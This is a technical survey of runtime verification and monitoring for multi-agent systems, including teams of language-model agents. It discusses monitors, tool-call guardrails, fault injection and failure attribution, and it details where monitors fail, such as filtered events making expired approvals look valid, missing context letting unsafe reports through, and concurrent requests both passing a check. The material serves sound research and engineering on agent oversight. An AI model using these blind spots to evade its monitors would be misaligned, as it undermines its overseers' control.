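The original program meets the requirement without any assumptions, so the longer proof still applies if the driver accelerates when it is unsafe. The modified program has only the shorter proof, which no longer applies if the driver does this. The monitor reports the same violation in both cases, so engineers have to know what depends on the assumption, as with the video server.

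Violations could be common in ordinary traffic. The expression excludes "driver accelerates" and "not safe" in either order, so it is also violated when the road becomes unsafe while the driver is accelerating. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the monitor reports a violation even if the driver reacts at once. Strictly speaking, the proof then stays invalid for the rest of the run, unless engineers can show that the car has returned to a state the proof covers.

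During testing, engineers can correct the assumptions and repeat the proof. On the road, eight minutes is far too long. The researchers suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system, but in this example the person caused the violation, so a failsafe system seems the better choice.

Even if the monitor reports no violation, the proof may not apply, for two reasons. First, the monitor receives only beliefs about the road, so it cannot detect a sensor that wrongly reports "safe". Second, the modelled environment may allow fewer behaviours than the trace expression. The formula published for generating the model requires exactly one of two mutually exclusive events, so it would leave out a driver who touches neither pedal, although the monitor accepts this behaviour. If the software follows the formula, the proof does not cover this everyday situation and the monitor gives no warning.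 Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet proved that the generated model matches the expression.

### What a team can achieve

Engineers may also want to prove that a group of agents can reach a goal whatever the others do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses this as ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ψ, meaning that the agents in the coalition Γ have a strategy that guarantees ψ. Ferrando and Malvone (2021), in *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, give the example of a Mars rover that must photograph a rock and return to its place behind the ship. Before it starts, a mechanic checks its arm, its mast or its wheels, and then approves or refuses the mission. The example has three complications:

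- **Coalition:** The rover cannot guarantee success alone, because the mechanic may refuse. Together they can.
- **Imperfect information:** The rover does not know which part the mechanic is checking, so it must act the same way in all three cases.
- **Memory:** The rover is at the rock both before and after it takes the photograph. It must take the photograph the first time and drive back the second time, so it needs to remember what it has done.

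This small example is easy to solve by hand. But as with strategies for uncertain probabilities, no algorithm can answer such questions for every system if agents have imperfect information and unlimited memory. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied the missing formal proof of this previously announced result in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

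For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the proof constructs a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a coalition that tries to keep the game out of an error state forever, and they have a strategy for doing so exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether a coalition has a strategy could therefore determine whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

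The game has a finite number of states, while the machine's memory is an unlimited tape. The proof solves this by spreading the tape over the possible courses of the game. Agent 3's choices create branches, each of which stands for one cell of the tape or for a separator between two cells. Suppose the machine is reading cell 2 and moves right:

1. In the branch for cell 2, agent 1 must choose the action "move right" to avoid the error state.
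2. Agent 1 has made the same observations in the branch for the separator next to cell 2, so it must choose the same action there.
3. This puts the separator's branch in a state where agent 2 must choose "move right".
4. Agent 2 cannot distinguish this branch from the one for cell 3, so it chooses "move right" there too. The branch for cell 3 now records that the machine is reading cell 3.

The agents' partial views thus force them to copy each step of the computation correctly from one cell to the next.

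The problem becomes solvable if every agent observes the full state, or if the agents have no memory. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that it is also solvable for agents with memory if their observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent observes at least as much as the next. A central controller that receives everything its robots observe could fit this pattern, but two robots that each see a different aisle do not.

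### Proving one part and monitoring the rest

In *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) look for parts of the system in which the relevant agents have full information. They cut out each part and replace everything outside it with a single state. In a pessimistic version, every basic statement is false in this state, so if the coalition succeeds, it also succeeds in the full system. In an optimistic version, every basic statement is true in this state, so if the coalition fails, it also fails in the full system.

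A model checker examines these parts before the mission. The procedure then removes the remaining coalition operators from the formula, which leaves an ordinary temporal formula for a monitor to check. In the rover's case, the uncertainty about the mechanic's check matters only before the mission starts. A model checker can prove in advance that a rover ready behind the ship can photograph the rock and return, so the monitor only has to establish that the mission has reached this point.

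A verdict of true shows that all the agents in the system can achieve the monitored part if they cooperate, because they just did. The rover and the mechanic are the only agents in their system, so this answers the original question. In a larger system, a verdict of true does not show that a smaller coalition could succeed against the others.

A verdict of false shows only that the goal can fail in at least one execution. For example, if the goal is never to enter an error state and the mechanic refuses the mission, the monitor returns false, although the rover and the mechanic could have avoided the error by cooperating. According to the paper's main theorem, a false verdict proves that even all the agents together cannot achieve the goal, but this does not follow. If the goal is instead to return eventually with a photograph, a refusal does not produce a false verdict, because the monitor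 has no model of the mission and cannot rule out a later success.

In experiments with 10,000 random systems at each level of imperfect information, the procedure returned true or false in more than 80% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes verdicts of false and because Ferrando and Malvone had no collection of realistic systems to test. Model checking took about 70% of the running time when agents could observe almost everything, but monitoring took about 90% when they could observe nothing, because the procedure split the system into many small parts and ran monitors for each.

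### When missing does not mean false

The monitor may also have imperfect information. An ordinary monitor for linear temporal logic treats every statement missing from an event as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) shows how this leads to wrong verdicts for a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or alpha, beta and gamma radiation from one another.

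In the example, the first barrel has a cut, and there is gamma radiation. The monitor receives neither fact, so it wrongly concludes both that the rover found no cut and correctly moved on to the next barrel, and that the rover broke a rule by aborting the mission without gamma radiation.

The improved monitor uses separate symbols for "cut" and "no cut". If neither is present, the monitor has no information. When it cannot distinguish two statements, it records a value only if both are true or both are false. It then has six possible verdicts, depending on which outcomes remain possible:

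| Verdict | Can end as true | Can end as false | Can remain unknown forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no | no |
| False | no | yes | no |
| Undefined | no | no | yes |
| Open, but never false | yes | no | yes |
| Open, but never true | no | yes | yes |
| Completely open | yes | yes | yes |

Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever this monitor returns true or false, a monitor with full information would return the same verdict. In the barrel example, the monitor returns open verdicts instead of the two wrong ones, and the rover could respond by taking another picture.

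The monitor can also use resources to get better information, such as energy to switch on another sensor. Suppose it takes 2 units of energy to distinguish cuts from stains and 3 to distinguish the types of radiation, and the budget is 3. The monitor uses the formula to estimate how useful each distinction would be and chooses the best selection within the budget. In a more flexible version, it chooses again after a fixed number of steps.

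This helps with a requirement that holds if either of two rules holds: there is never a cut one step after the rover reaches a barrel, or there is never gamma radiation at a barrel. To refute the requirement, the monitor must refute both rules, but it lacks the resources to make both distinctions at once. In the example, it first distinguishes the types of radiation and finds gamma radiation at the first barrel. Two steps into the run, it switches to the other distinction and finds a cut. In the opposite order, it would have missed the violation. The order was right only because the two options had equal scores and the tie-breaking rule selects the larger group of statements.

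The estimates made little difference in a larger experiment with 10,000 random formulas and 100 random traces. Compared with a baseline that treated all statements alike, the best scoring method reduced undefined verdicts from 3.0% to 1.7%, but true or false verdicts rose only from 45.1% to 45.3%. The method might help more with realistic requirements. So far, it covers one monitor for one robot, and Ferrando and Malvone leave teams to future work.

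### How much a monitor needs to observe

No monitor could detect the warehouse robot's slipping wheels, because healthy and faulty runs produced the same observations. In Ferrando's general condition, a monitor has enough information exactly when any two histories it cannot distinguish require the same answer.

A small experiment illustrates both ways of getting this wrong. An agent may send a report about an incident only after it has approval for that incident. In seven prepared sequences, there were eight attempts to send a report, of which six were unsafe. One monitor checked approvals, and another checked the destination and the text. The experiment varied what the approval monitor received:

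| Information for the approval monitor | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, with the incident | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals and reports, without the incident | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only | 0 | 2 |

When the monitor had no record of which incident each message concerned, it treated approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B the same as approval and a report for A, so it let an unsafe report through. When it had no record of the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

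Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also change what a rule means. In another of Ferrando's tests, an approval remains valid for six observations. If engineers filter out routine diagnostic messages to save time, the monitor counts fewer observations, so an approval that should have expired still appears valid.

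## A code-review team of language-model agents: checking rules across agents

The hospital and rover monitors received their events in a single sequence. A team of language-model agents may have no such sequence, because its members work at the same time and learn about one another's work only through messages. A rule that covers several agents must therefore specify whose information is used to check it.

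*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses the example of a team of agents that reviews changes to a program. An orchestrator sends a patch (a proposed change) to a test runner and a security reviewer. Both report to a committer, which decides whether to merge the patch into the program. The committer may merge only if the required tests have passed with no later failure, the security reviewer has cleared the patch with no later critical finding, and both results concern the version it is about to merge. The rule covers later results because a reviewer may send a good result and then find a problem.

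### Which events come before which

Clocks on different machines can disagree, so timestamps do not reliably show which of two events came first. Causal order, which does not depend on timestamps, places event A before event B if the same agent performed A before B, if A is the sending of a message and B is the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to B. If neither event comes before the other in this order, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other. An event's causal past consists of the event itself and every event that comes before it.

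Agents can track causal order with vector clocks. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every member of the team, and adds 1 to its own counter at each of its events. It attaches the list to every message it sends. The receiver compares the attached list with its own, keeps the larger value for each counter, and then adds 1 to its own counter for the receipt. The committer's counter for the test runner therefore equals the number of the test runner's events in the committer's causal past.

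Suppose the team reviews version 7 of a patch. The table below shows the counters for the test runner, the security reviewer and the committer, in that order. It omits the orchestrator's counter for brevity.

| Event | Counters |
|---|---|
| Test runner starts on version 7 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Required tests pass | (2, 0, 0) |
| Test runner sends the result | (3, 0, 0) |
| Security reviewer starts, clears version 7 and reports (three events) | (0, 3, 0) |
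| Committer receives the test result | (3, 0, 1) |
| Committer receives the security result | (3, 3, 2) |
| An additional test fails | (4, 0, 0) |
| Test runner sends the failure | (5, 0, 0) |
| Committer receives the proposal to merge version 7 | (3, 3, 3) |
| Committer decides to merge | (3, 3, 4) |
| Committer merges version 7 | (3, 3, 5) |
| Committer receives the failure | (5, 3, 6) |

### A correct decision to merge a faulty patch

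The failure is the test runner's fourth event, but the committer's counter for the test runner is still 3 when it decides. The failure and the decision are therefore concurrent, even though the failure appears earlier in the table. The committer follows its rule correctly but merges a faulty patch because the message about the failure is still in transit.

A monitor with a complete log, ordered by sending time, would have found the failure and blocked the merge. Bollig instead judges the decision by the information that had reached the committer. This is fair to the committer, but it doesn't help the program's owner, who now has a faulty patch. The owner could change the rule so that the test runner must first report that all its tests are complete. This would have stopped the merge, but the committer would have to wait for the slowest test. Or the committer could ask the test runner for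 its latest status just before merging. This leaves less time for a failure to go unseen, but a test can still fail between the reply and the merge.

### The rule in Causal Past Logic

Causal Past Logic expresses rules about what has happened so far, from the point of view of one agent. Its main operators are:

- **Y φ**: φ was true at this agent's previous event.
- **φ S ψ** ("φ since ψ"): ψ was true at some event of this agent, up to and including the current one, and φ has been true at every event of this agent after that.
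- **@A(φ)**: φ was true at agent A's latest event in the causal past. Similarly, @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.

The committer's rule is:

```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
∧ @Security.candidate = candidate
∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
∧ @Security((status ≠ critical ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)
```

The two equations require that the latest results concern the version in the merge proposal. The two "since" conditions require a good result that no later event has cancelled. A reviewer sets its status to "pending" whenever it starts on a new version, so a pass for version 6 cannot count for version 7. The test condition works like this:

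| Test runner's statuses, latest last | Test condition |
|---|---|
| pending, passed | true |
| pending, passed, checking | true |
| pending, passed, checking, failed | false |
| pending, passed, failed, passed | true |
| pending, passed, pending | false |

If the committer learns that the test runner has moved on to version 8, it can no longer merge version 7, even though version 7 passed. A team that reviews several patches at once therefore needs separate reviewers or separate records for each patch.

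### How the monitor's data travel

After each event, an agent's monitor evaluates every part of the rule for that agent. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the agent's previous event, so the monitor needs no stored history.

The monitor also keeps a table with one row per agent. Each row holds the latest truth values and version number the monitor has for that agent. Every message carries the sender's table and vector clock. The receiver replaces a row only if the sender's counter for that agent is higher than its own.

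In the example, the test runner's first report carries a row with version 7, the test condition as "true" and the counter at 3. The committer copies this row, so it never has to reconstruct the test runner's history. The later message carries "false" and the counter at 5. If the later message arrived first, the committer would keep "false", which has the higher counter, when the older "true" arrived. A committer that used the last message to arrive would wrongly switch back to "true". Rows can also travel through other agents, so the committer might first learn of the failure from the orchestrator.

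Bollig proves that the monitor always returns the value the logic defines for the agent's current event, even if messages arrive out of order, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. The theorem assumes that every message carries the monitor's data, and it does not cover the quality of the reviews. If the security reviewer overlooks a vulnerability and clears the patch, the monitor correctly reports that the review cleared it.

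For the committer's rule, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With a test formula of 16 conditions, increasing the team from 2 to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes. A formula with 128 conditions on 128 variables took up to 3 milliseconds per event and added 58 kilobytes. These times exclude encoding and transmission, but are much shorter than the seconds a language model often needs to respond.

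### Observing an action or holding it

The committer evaluates its rule in its own program. AgenticRV, the software Ferrando used for the approval experiments described earlier, instead connects separate monitors to the places where agents act. It has adapters for LangGraph (a framework for agent workflows), MCP (a protocol for calling external tools) and A2A (a protocol for delegating tasks to other agents).

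An adapter can observe an action, reporting that it is happening or has happened, or hold a request until the monitors' verdicts arrive and then decide whether to let it through. Only holding can prevent an effect. In the review team, an adapter could hold the committer's merge command, whereas a failed test would be an observation. A progress report from a remote agent is also an observation, because AgenticRV does not control what that agent does next. Evidence that somebody has approved an action must come from a part of the application that the engineers trust, so a language model's statement is not enough.

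Under the conditions given earlier, blocking prevents every unsafe effect. The proof is by induction. Before the first effect, nothing unsafe has happened. After that, each request is either blocked, which adds no effect, or released after passing a check against all the effects completed so far.

One of these conditions is that effects pass through the checkpoint one at a time, and a team can easily violate it. Suppose each test run may justify only one merge, and two committers request merges based on the same run at the same moment. If the software checks both requests before either merge is complete, both will pass.

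AgenticRV collects all events centrally, in the order they arrive. In the review team, its monitor might have received the failed test before the merge request and blocked the merge. A central monitor is therefore the better choice when the whole team runs on one system with fast, reliable event delivery. Ferrando does not cover reconstructing events from several systems, which still requires causal order.

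### Two diagnostics that change the verdict

Engineers choose which events and details each monitor receives, which keeps passwords and private texts away from monitors that don't need them. The information a monitor needs depends on the rule it checks. A monitor checking for approval doesn't need the approver's credentials if it receives a trusted yes or no, but one checking where a report is going needs the destination or a reliable classification of it.

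As noted earlier, a filter can also make an expired approval look valid, because the monitor counts fewer steps. In Ferrando's main example, an agent handles a computer incident. It may carry out a repair only if approval came at most six steps ago and it saved a checkpoint at most three steps ago. Each tool request and each completed tool call counts as one step:

| Event | Step with all events | Step without diagnostics |
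|---|---|---|
| Approval completed | 1 | 1 |
| First diagnostic requested | 2 | – |
| First diagnostic completed | 3 | – |
| Second diagnostic requested | 4 | – |
| Second diagnostic completed | 5 | – |
| Checkpoint requested | 6 | 2 |
| Checkpoint completed | 7 | 3 |
| Repair requested | 8 | 4 |
| **Age of the approval** | **7 steps** | **3 steps** |
| **Verdict on the repair** | **reject** | **permit** |

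The filter removed nothing about approvals, checkpoints or repairs, yet it reversed the verdict. If the owner cares about the approval's age in minutes, the rule should use timestamps, and then the diagnostics would not affect the verdict.

### One monitor for the history, another for the text

Ferrando tested AgenticRV with two monitors. The history monitor checked approvals and checkpoints, and also whether the application had classified a report as secret, but it did not receive the report's text. The text monitor checked the wording and destination of each report but had no history. A script carried out seven prepared sequences with 34 tool requests, of which 6 were unsafe:

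| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| History monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Text monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The history monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report that the application had classified as harmless. The text monitor missed one repair without approval and one with an expired approval. The sequences were written to test these rules, so the zeros in the last row do not estimate how often the monitors would fail in practice. In four further runs, a small language model chose the actions. The history monitor permitted the safe run and blocked the intended violation in each of the other three.

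Ferrando also compared the history monitor with an independent program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events, and their verdicts always agreed. A minimal workflow took 0.22 milliseconds without AgenticRV, 0.92 with AgenticRV but no monitor, and 1.33 with both. That monitor did no real checking, so the figures exclude the time needed to evaluate a rule.

### Rules on tool calls

Other systems have their own rule languages. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before a money transfer (trigger), if the recipient is not a verified family member (check), the user must confirm the transfer (response). Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or make the model reconsider. A check can use the agent's history, but the language has no operator such as "since", so an engineer would have to program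 the committer's test condition by hand.

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Excluding two categories in which the programs did not contain the requested fault, the share is 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. However, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless, and the researchers let them run after inspecting them. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so the rules would probably catch fewer risks of other kinds.

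With the rules, a household agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% without them. Its completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle always complied with the traffic rules.

Agent-C enforces rules about the order of tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's agent that may open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email and confirmed that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C turns the rule into a logical formula. Before each tool call, a solver determines whether the call would break the rule, given the calls so far. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call.

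In tests with a shop and an airline, agents with open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time on average without protection, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C reaches 100% by design, because each call runs only after the solver accepts it. This guarantee covers only the formal rules, so an agent can still break the shop's policy if the policy was translated into those rules incorrectly.

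Agent-C also raised the share of tasks that agents completed successfully and within the rules, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment with blocking alone. Monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The review attributes Agent-C's gain to the permitted alternatives it generates. Each finding comes from a single study, but together they suggest that an agent needs a permitted next step after a refusal. The committer, for instance, could request a new test run or ask a person to decide.

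### Warnings from a learned model

These rules apply to the action at hand, whereas *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether the agent is heading for a violation. Experts choose true-or-false statements such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of true and false values is a state. From recorded runs, the software counts how often the agent moves from one state to another, which gives a Markov chain like those of the underwater vehicles. It adds 1 to the count of every possible move so that it does not treat a rare move as impossible. During operation, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, for example, it adds a warning to the language model's instructions.

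In a household simulation, such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. ProbGuard also predicted violations in seven driving scenarios, although the driving software was not a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms, and the average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, though 0.01 seconds is too short to be of practical use. With a threshold of 0.7, the warnings came between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead.

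Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each driving model from only 30 runs, far too few to set a formal limit on its error, and the model stays fixed after deployment. AgentGuard, which Dantas and colleagues mention briefly, instead learns while the agent operates, so it can follow changes in behaviour, though it presumably has little data early on. It uses a Markov decision process, which also represents the choices an agent can make.

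A learned model could help with the patch whose failure report was still in transit. If 6 of the last 100 versions that passed the required tests later failed an additional one, the owner could estimate the risk of merging immediately at about 6%. The owner could use this estimate to decide whether to wait for the remaining tests, although Causal Past Logic cannot express it.

### Place, time and meaning

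Some violations consist of actions that are each permitted on their own. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and changes the cargo list. The list still has "cargo" in the usual field, but its free text mentions ammunition. A medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses its protection, so it must not cross the line with the marking. To detect the violation, the system has to combine the aircraft's location, the earlier grant of the marking and the meaning of the text.

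The researchers therefore use three monitors, for place, time and meaning, and combine their verdicts. They tested different combinations on nine sequences that led to a violation and nine harmless ones:

| Monitors | Violations that still occurred | Harmless sequences with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair (place and meaning) | 33% | 0% |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 11% | 0% |
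| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0% | 0% |
| Checks on single calls, without history | 67% | 33% |

Because there were only nine sequences, the true rate could be as high as 30% even though the observed rate was 0%. The researchers then generated 400 variations in each of two settings, and the three monitors together missed no violation. But the variations came from the same seven families of violations, which the researchers had designed with their own rules in mind.

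In another simulation, a planning program that did not know the rules broke at least one in 77% of 400 missions without the monitors, and in none with them. The monitors reduced the share of missions in which it delivered the patient's record from 100% to 85%. In the other 60 missions, no permitted hospital was within reach, so refusing to deliver the record was correct.

### When a rule depends on the meaning of a text

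The main objection to all these systems is that such rules need a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes that a proof about the monitor does not remove. The committer's rule has the same problem. Although it compares only version numbers and statuses, it relies on the interpretation of the security reviewer, which is itself a language model.

One partial answer is to mark uncertain verdicts. The evacuation monitors use four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. When a result depends on a guess about a text, the verdict contains "presumably", and the owner can choose whether the system refuses the action or asks a person. In the table above, this choice accounts for the difference between 11% and 0%. However, "presumably" gives no error rate, and Kekatos and colleagues recognized meaning with a fixed list of words, which misses ammunition described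 in other terms.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses error rates to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The limit holds however the errors are related. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of private texts, and a text gets out only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of private texts. If they miss exactly the same texts, both miss 5%, so 5% is the safe limit. As with the ambulance and its backup, assuming independence could badly understate the risk. On benchmarks for tool-using agents, the method gave a better balance of security and usefulness than earlier methods. It still needs correct error rates, and a detector that misses 5% of private emails may miss far more private data in program code.

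Classifying actions can be difficult too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules, such as "a payment requires earlier approval", to recorded runs of agents. It recognized payments and approvals by keywords in tool names. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to identify acknowledgements, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After corrections, the rules flagged 70% of the runs in which an attack had succeeded, but also 29% of the harmless runs. In banking tasks, the corresponding figures were 97% and 79%.

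The researchers attribute the false alarms mainly to the recordings, which contained no approvals, so every payment appeared to lack one. A better classifier would not have solved this. Teams that want to check such rules have to record each approval as a separate event, with its time and the action it applies to.

### Who writes the rules

Experts wrote most of the rules in these studies. Writing rules takes time and requires knowledge of both the application and the logic. Language models can do part of this work. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec. The rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household agent, 96% of the tasks the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous tasks.

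A rule can be formally valid and still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The translations were valid in 96% of cases but correct in only 25%. Newer models may do much better. Bollig gave GPT-6 Astra each of two short rule descriptions three times, and all six final versions were correct.

In one of the six attempts, the model at first put "since" outside the @ operator, so the rule referred to the history of the agent making the decision instead of the agent whose status mattered. In the review team, the committer would look for a moment when its own latest information was "passed". If the test runner passed the patch, began an additional test and only then sent a message, the committer would receive just "checking" and wrongly refuse to merge. The model found the mistake by running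 tests it had written itself. An owner who cannot read the logic can also write tests, by listing a few short histories and the verdict each should get. The history "pending, passed, checking" would have exposed this error.

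## Teams of language-model agents: injecting faults and predicting failure

A team of language-model agents can fail without breaking any rule. For example, one agent may misread a web page and pass the mistake on to the others, who build a coherent but wrong answer on it. Engineers can prepare for such failures by injecting faults and observing how the team responds. They can also have a second program monitor each run and raise an alarm when it seems to be going wrong.

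Either way, the results apply to one configuration: the model behind each agent, the prompts (written instructions), the roles, the tools each agent may call, and who receives whose messages. Any of these may change between runs, for instance when a provider updates a model or a developer adds a sentence to a prompt.

The way agents are connected seems, by itself, to affect how a team fails. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 851 recorded runs by layout. Teams that pass work down a line tended to lose information on the way, teams with a central coordinator tended to have faulty final checks, and teams that share a common message pool tended to drift from the specification. In one team with a shared pool, a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted file transfers, the tester added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review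 accepted them. The layouts came from different software frameworks, which could also explain the differences, so Liu and colleagues did 408 further runs with several layouts in a single framework. They report the same broad pattern.

### Faults in messages, tools and model calls

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that engineers add to an existing team of agents. In the paper's running example, a planner agent prompts a language model for a short plan and sends the plan to a coder agent, which prompts the model for the program.

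The tool records each run as a tree of spans, where a span is the record of one operation. The top span covers the whole run, and the levels below it cover the phases (planning and coding), then the agents' steps, and then the individual model calls, tool calls and messages. A message's span contains the sender, the receiver, an identifier and, optionally, a preview and a digital fingerprint of the text. Engineers can compare the fingerprints to find the first message that differs between two runs.

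The tool can inject faults at the same points:

| Point in the run | Possible faults |
|---|---|
| Sending a message | delay, loss, shortened text |
| Receiving a message | delay, loss |
| Calling a tool | delay, missing tool, time-out, malformed result |
| Calling a model | delay, rate limit, time-out, network error, malformed reply |

A rule, such as "shorten every message from the planner to the coder", determines when a fault occurs. The affected span stays in its usual place in the tree and gets a label with the type of fault and the rule that caused it, so engineers can compare the normal and faulty runs side by side. The tool does not yet analyse the differences for them.

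### A delay of one second

The experiment used only delays. Seyedghorban and colleagues gave 30 programming tasks to the two-agent team and to ChatDev, a larger team whose agents design, write and test software. Each team did every task five times without a fault, five times with a one-second delay in the first model call of the planning phase, and five times with a one-second delay in a planning message. The researchers then divided the extra running time by the length of the delay. A result of 1 means that the run took one second longer:

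| Team | Delayed model call, mean | Delayed model call, median | Delayed message, mean | Delayed message, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | 48.1 | 13.9 | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, one second of delay apparently made a run almost a minute longer on average. The researchers attribute this to a cascade through later messages and model calls. But a delay does not change the content of the messages, so it is hard to see why it would add so much time unless something timed out. The difference could also be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time and one run may need more rounds of discussion than another. The means are far above the medians, so a few very slow runs probably dominate the means, and the means and medians rank the delays differently. The paper does not report how much the fault-free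 runs varied or whether the finished programs worked.

Chance can have a large effect on whether a failure recurs. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks and reran each task three times. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time, even though they had set the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. It recurred in all three reruns in only 41% of cases. An engineer who compares one normal run with one faulty run therefore can't tell what the fault changed.

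Luan and colleagues' tool, SymTrace, reduces the problem by replaying the recorded replies of models and tools up to a chosen step, then letting the run continue live. This raised the share of reproduced failures from 68% to 81%. Engineers could inject faults in the same way, by replaying a run up to the point of injection and then continuing it many times with the fault and many times without. The repetitions would still be necessary because the live part of the run varies.

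### What the team should do about a fault

An injected fault is a test only if somebody has written down the correct response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists faults with their correct responses. If an agent crashes, the coordinator should give its task to another agent, and if a message is malformed, the receiver should return an error. In the guide's sample test, a fake worker cites an invented study, and a critic agent should reject the result.

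Other tools differ in where they inject faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies faults in messages between agents. It describes AgentChaos as a tool that alters the language model's replies, and MAS-FIRE as a broader list of faults that includes message faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapts chaos engineering, Netflix's practice of causing failures in its live services, to evaluate agents that use tools.

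*AgentCheck* (2026) changes the results that tools return to a single agent. It has twelve types of fault in three groups, and its experiment covered five combinations of model and agent design. On average, the agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly and 92% of the security tests, but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data. An error message is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. Most of llmmas-otel's faults are easy to notice, so a team could withstand nearly all of them and still be unable to handle a plausible mistake. The shortened message is an exception, because a plan without its last two steps may still look complete.

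### Which step was decisive

Engineers know where the trouble began when they inject a fault, but someone has to work it out when a team fails by itself. Much of the research relies on two public collections of recorded runs, MAST and Who&When. MAST, by Mert Cemri and colleagues, classifies failures into 14 types in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Who&When contains 184 failed runs. In each, a person has marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

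People agree fairly well on where such errors are. Luan and colleagues had three annotators independently mark the earliest step at which a repair could have helped. All three chose the same step in 74% of the runs, and at least two did in 96%. They agreed less on the main type of failure, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

This is difficult partly because an error can enter a run long before it becomes decisive. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude search 88 Who&When runs for the step where the error first entered. In 40 runs Claude chose the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, in 37 it chose an earlier step, and in 11 a later one. The earlier step was usually a plan or a list of facts containing a wrong assumption that an agent later acted on. No human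 has yet checked a sample of Claude's annotations, but some of the earlier steps may well be better places to intervene.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs with a hand-built team, a problem that takes no judgment to detect. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to a different agent, most often the one that browses the web. A program trained to match the annotators would therefore learn to attribute these failures to the wrong component.

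### An auditor that reads along

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small language model to find the decisive error while the team is still working. After every step, this auditor receives only the task and the steps so far. It either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that gives the number of the decisive step, the responsible agent and a short reason.

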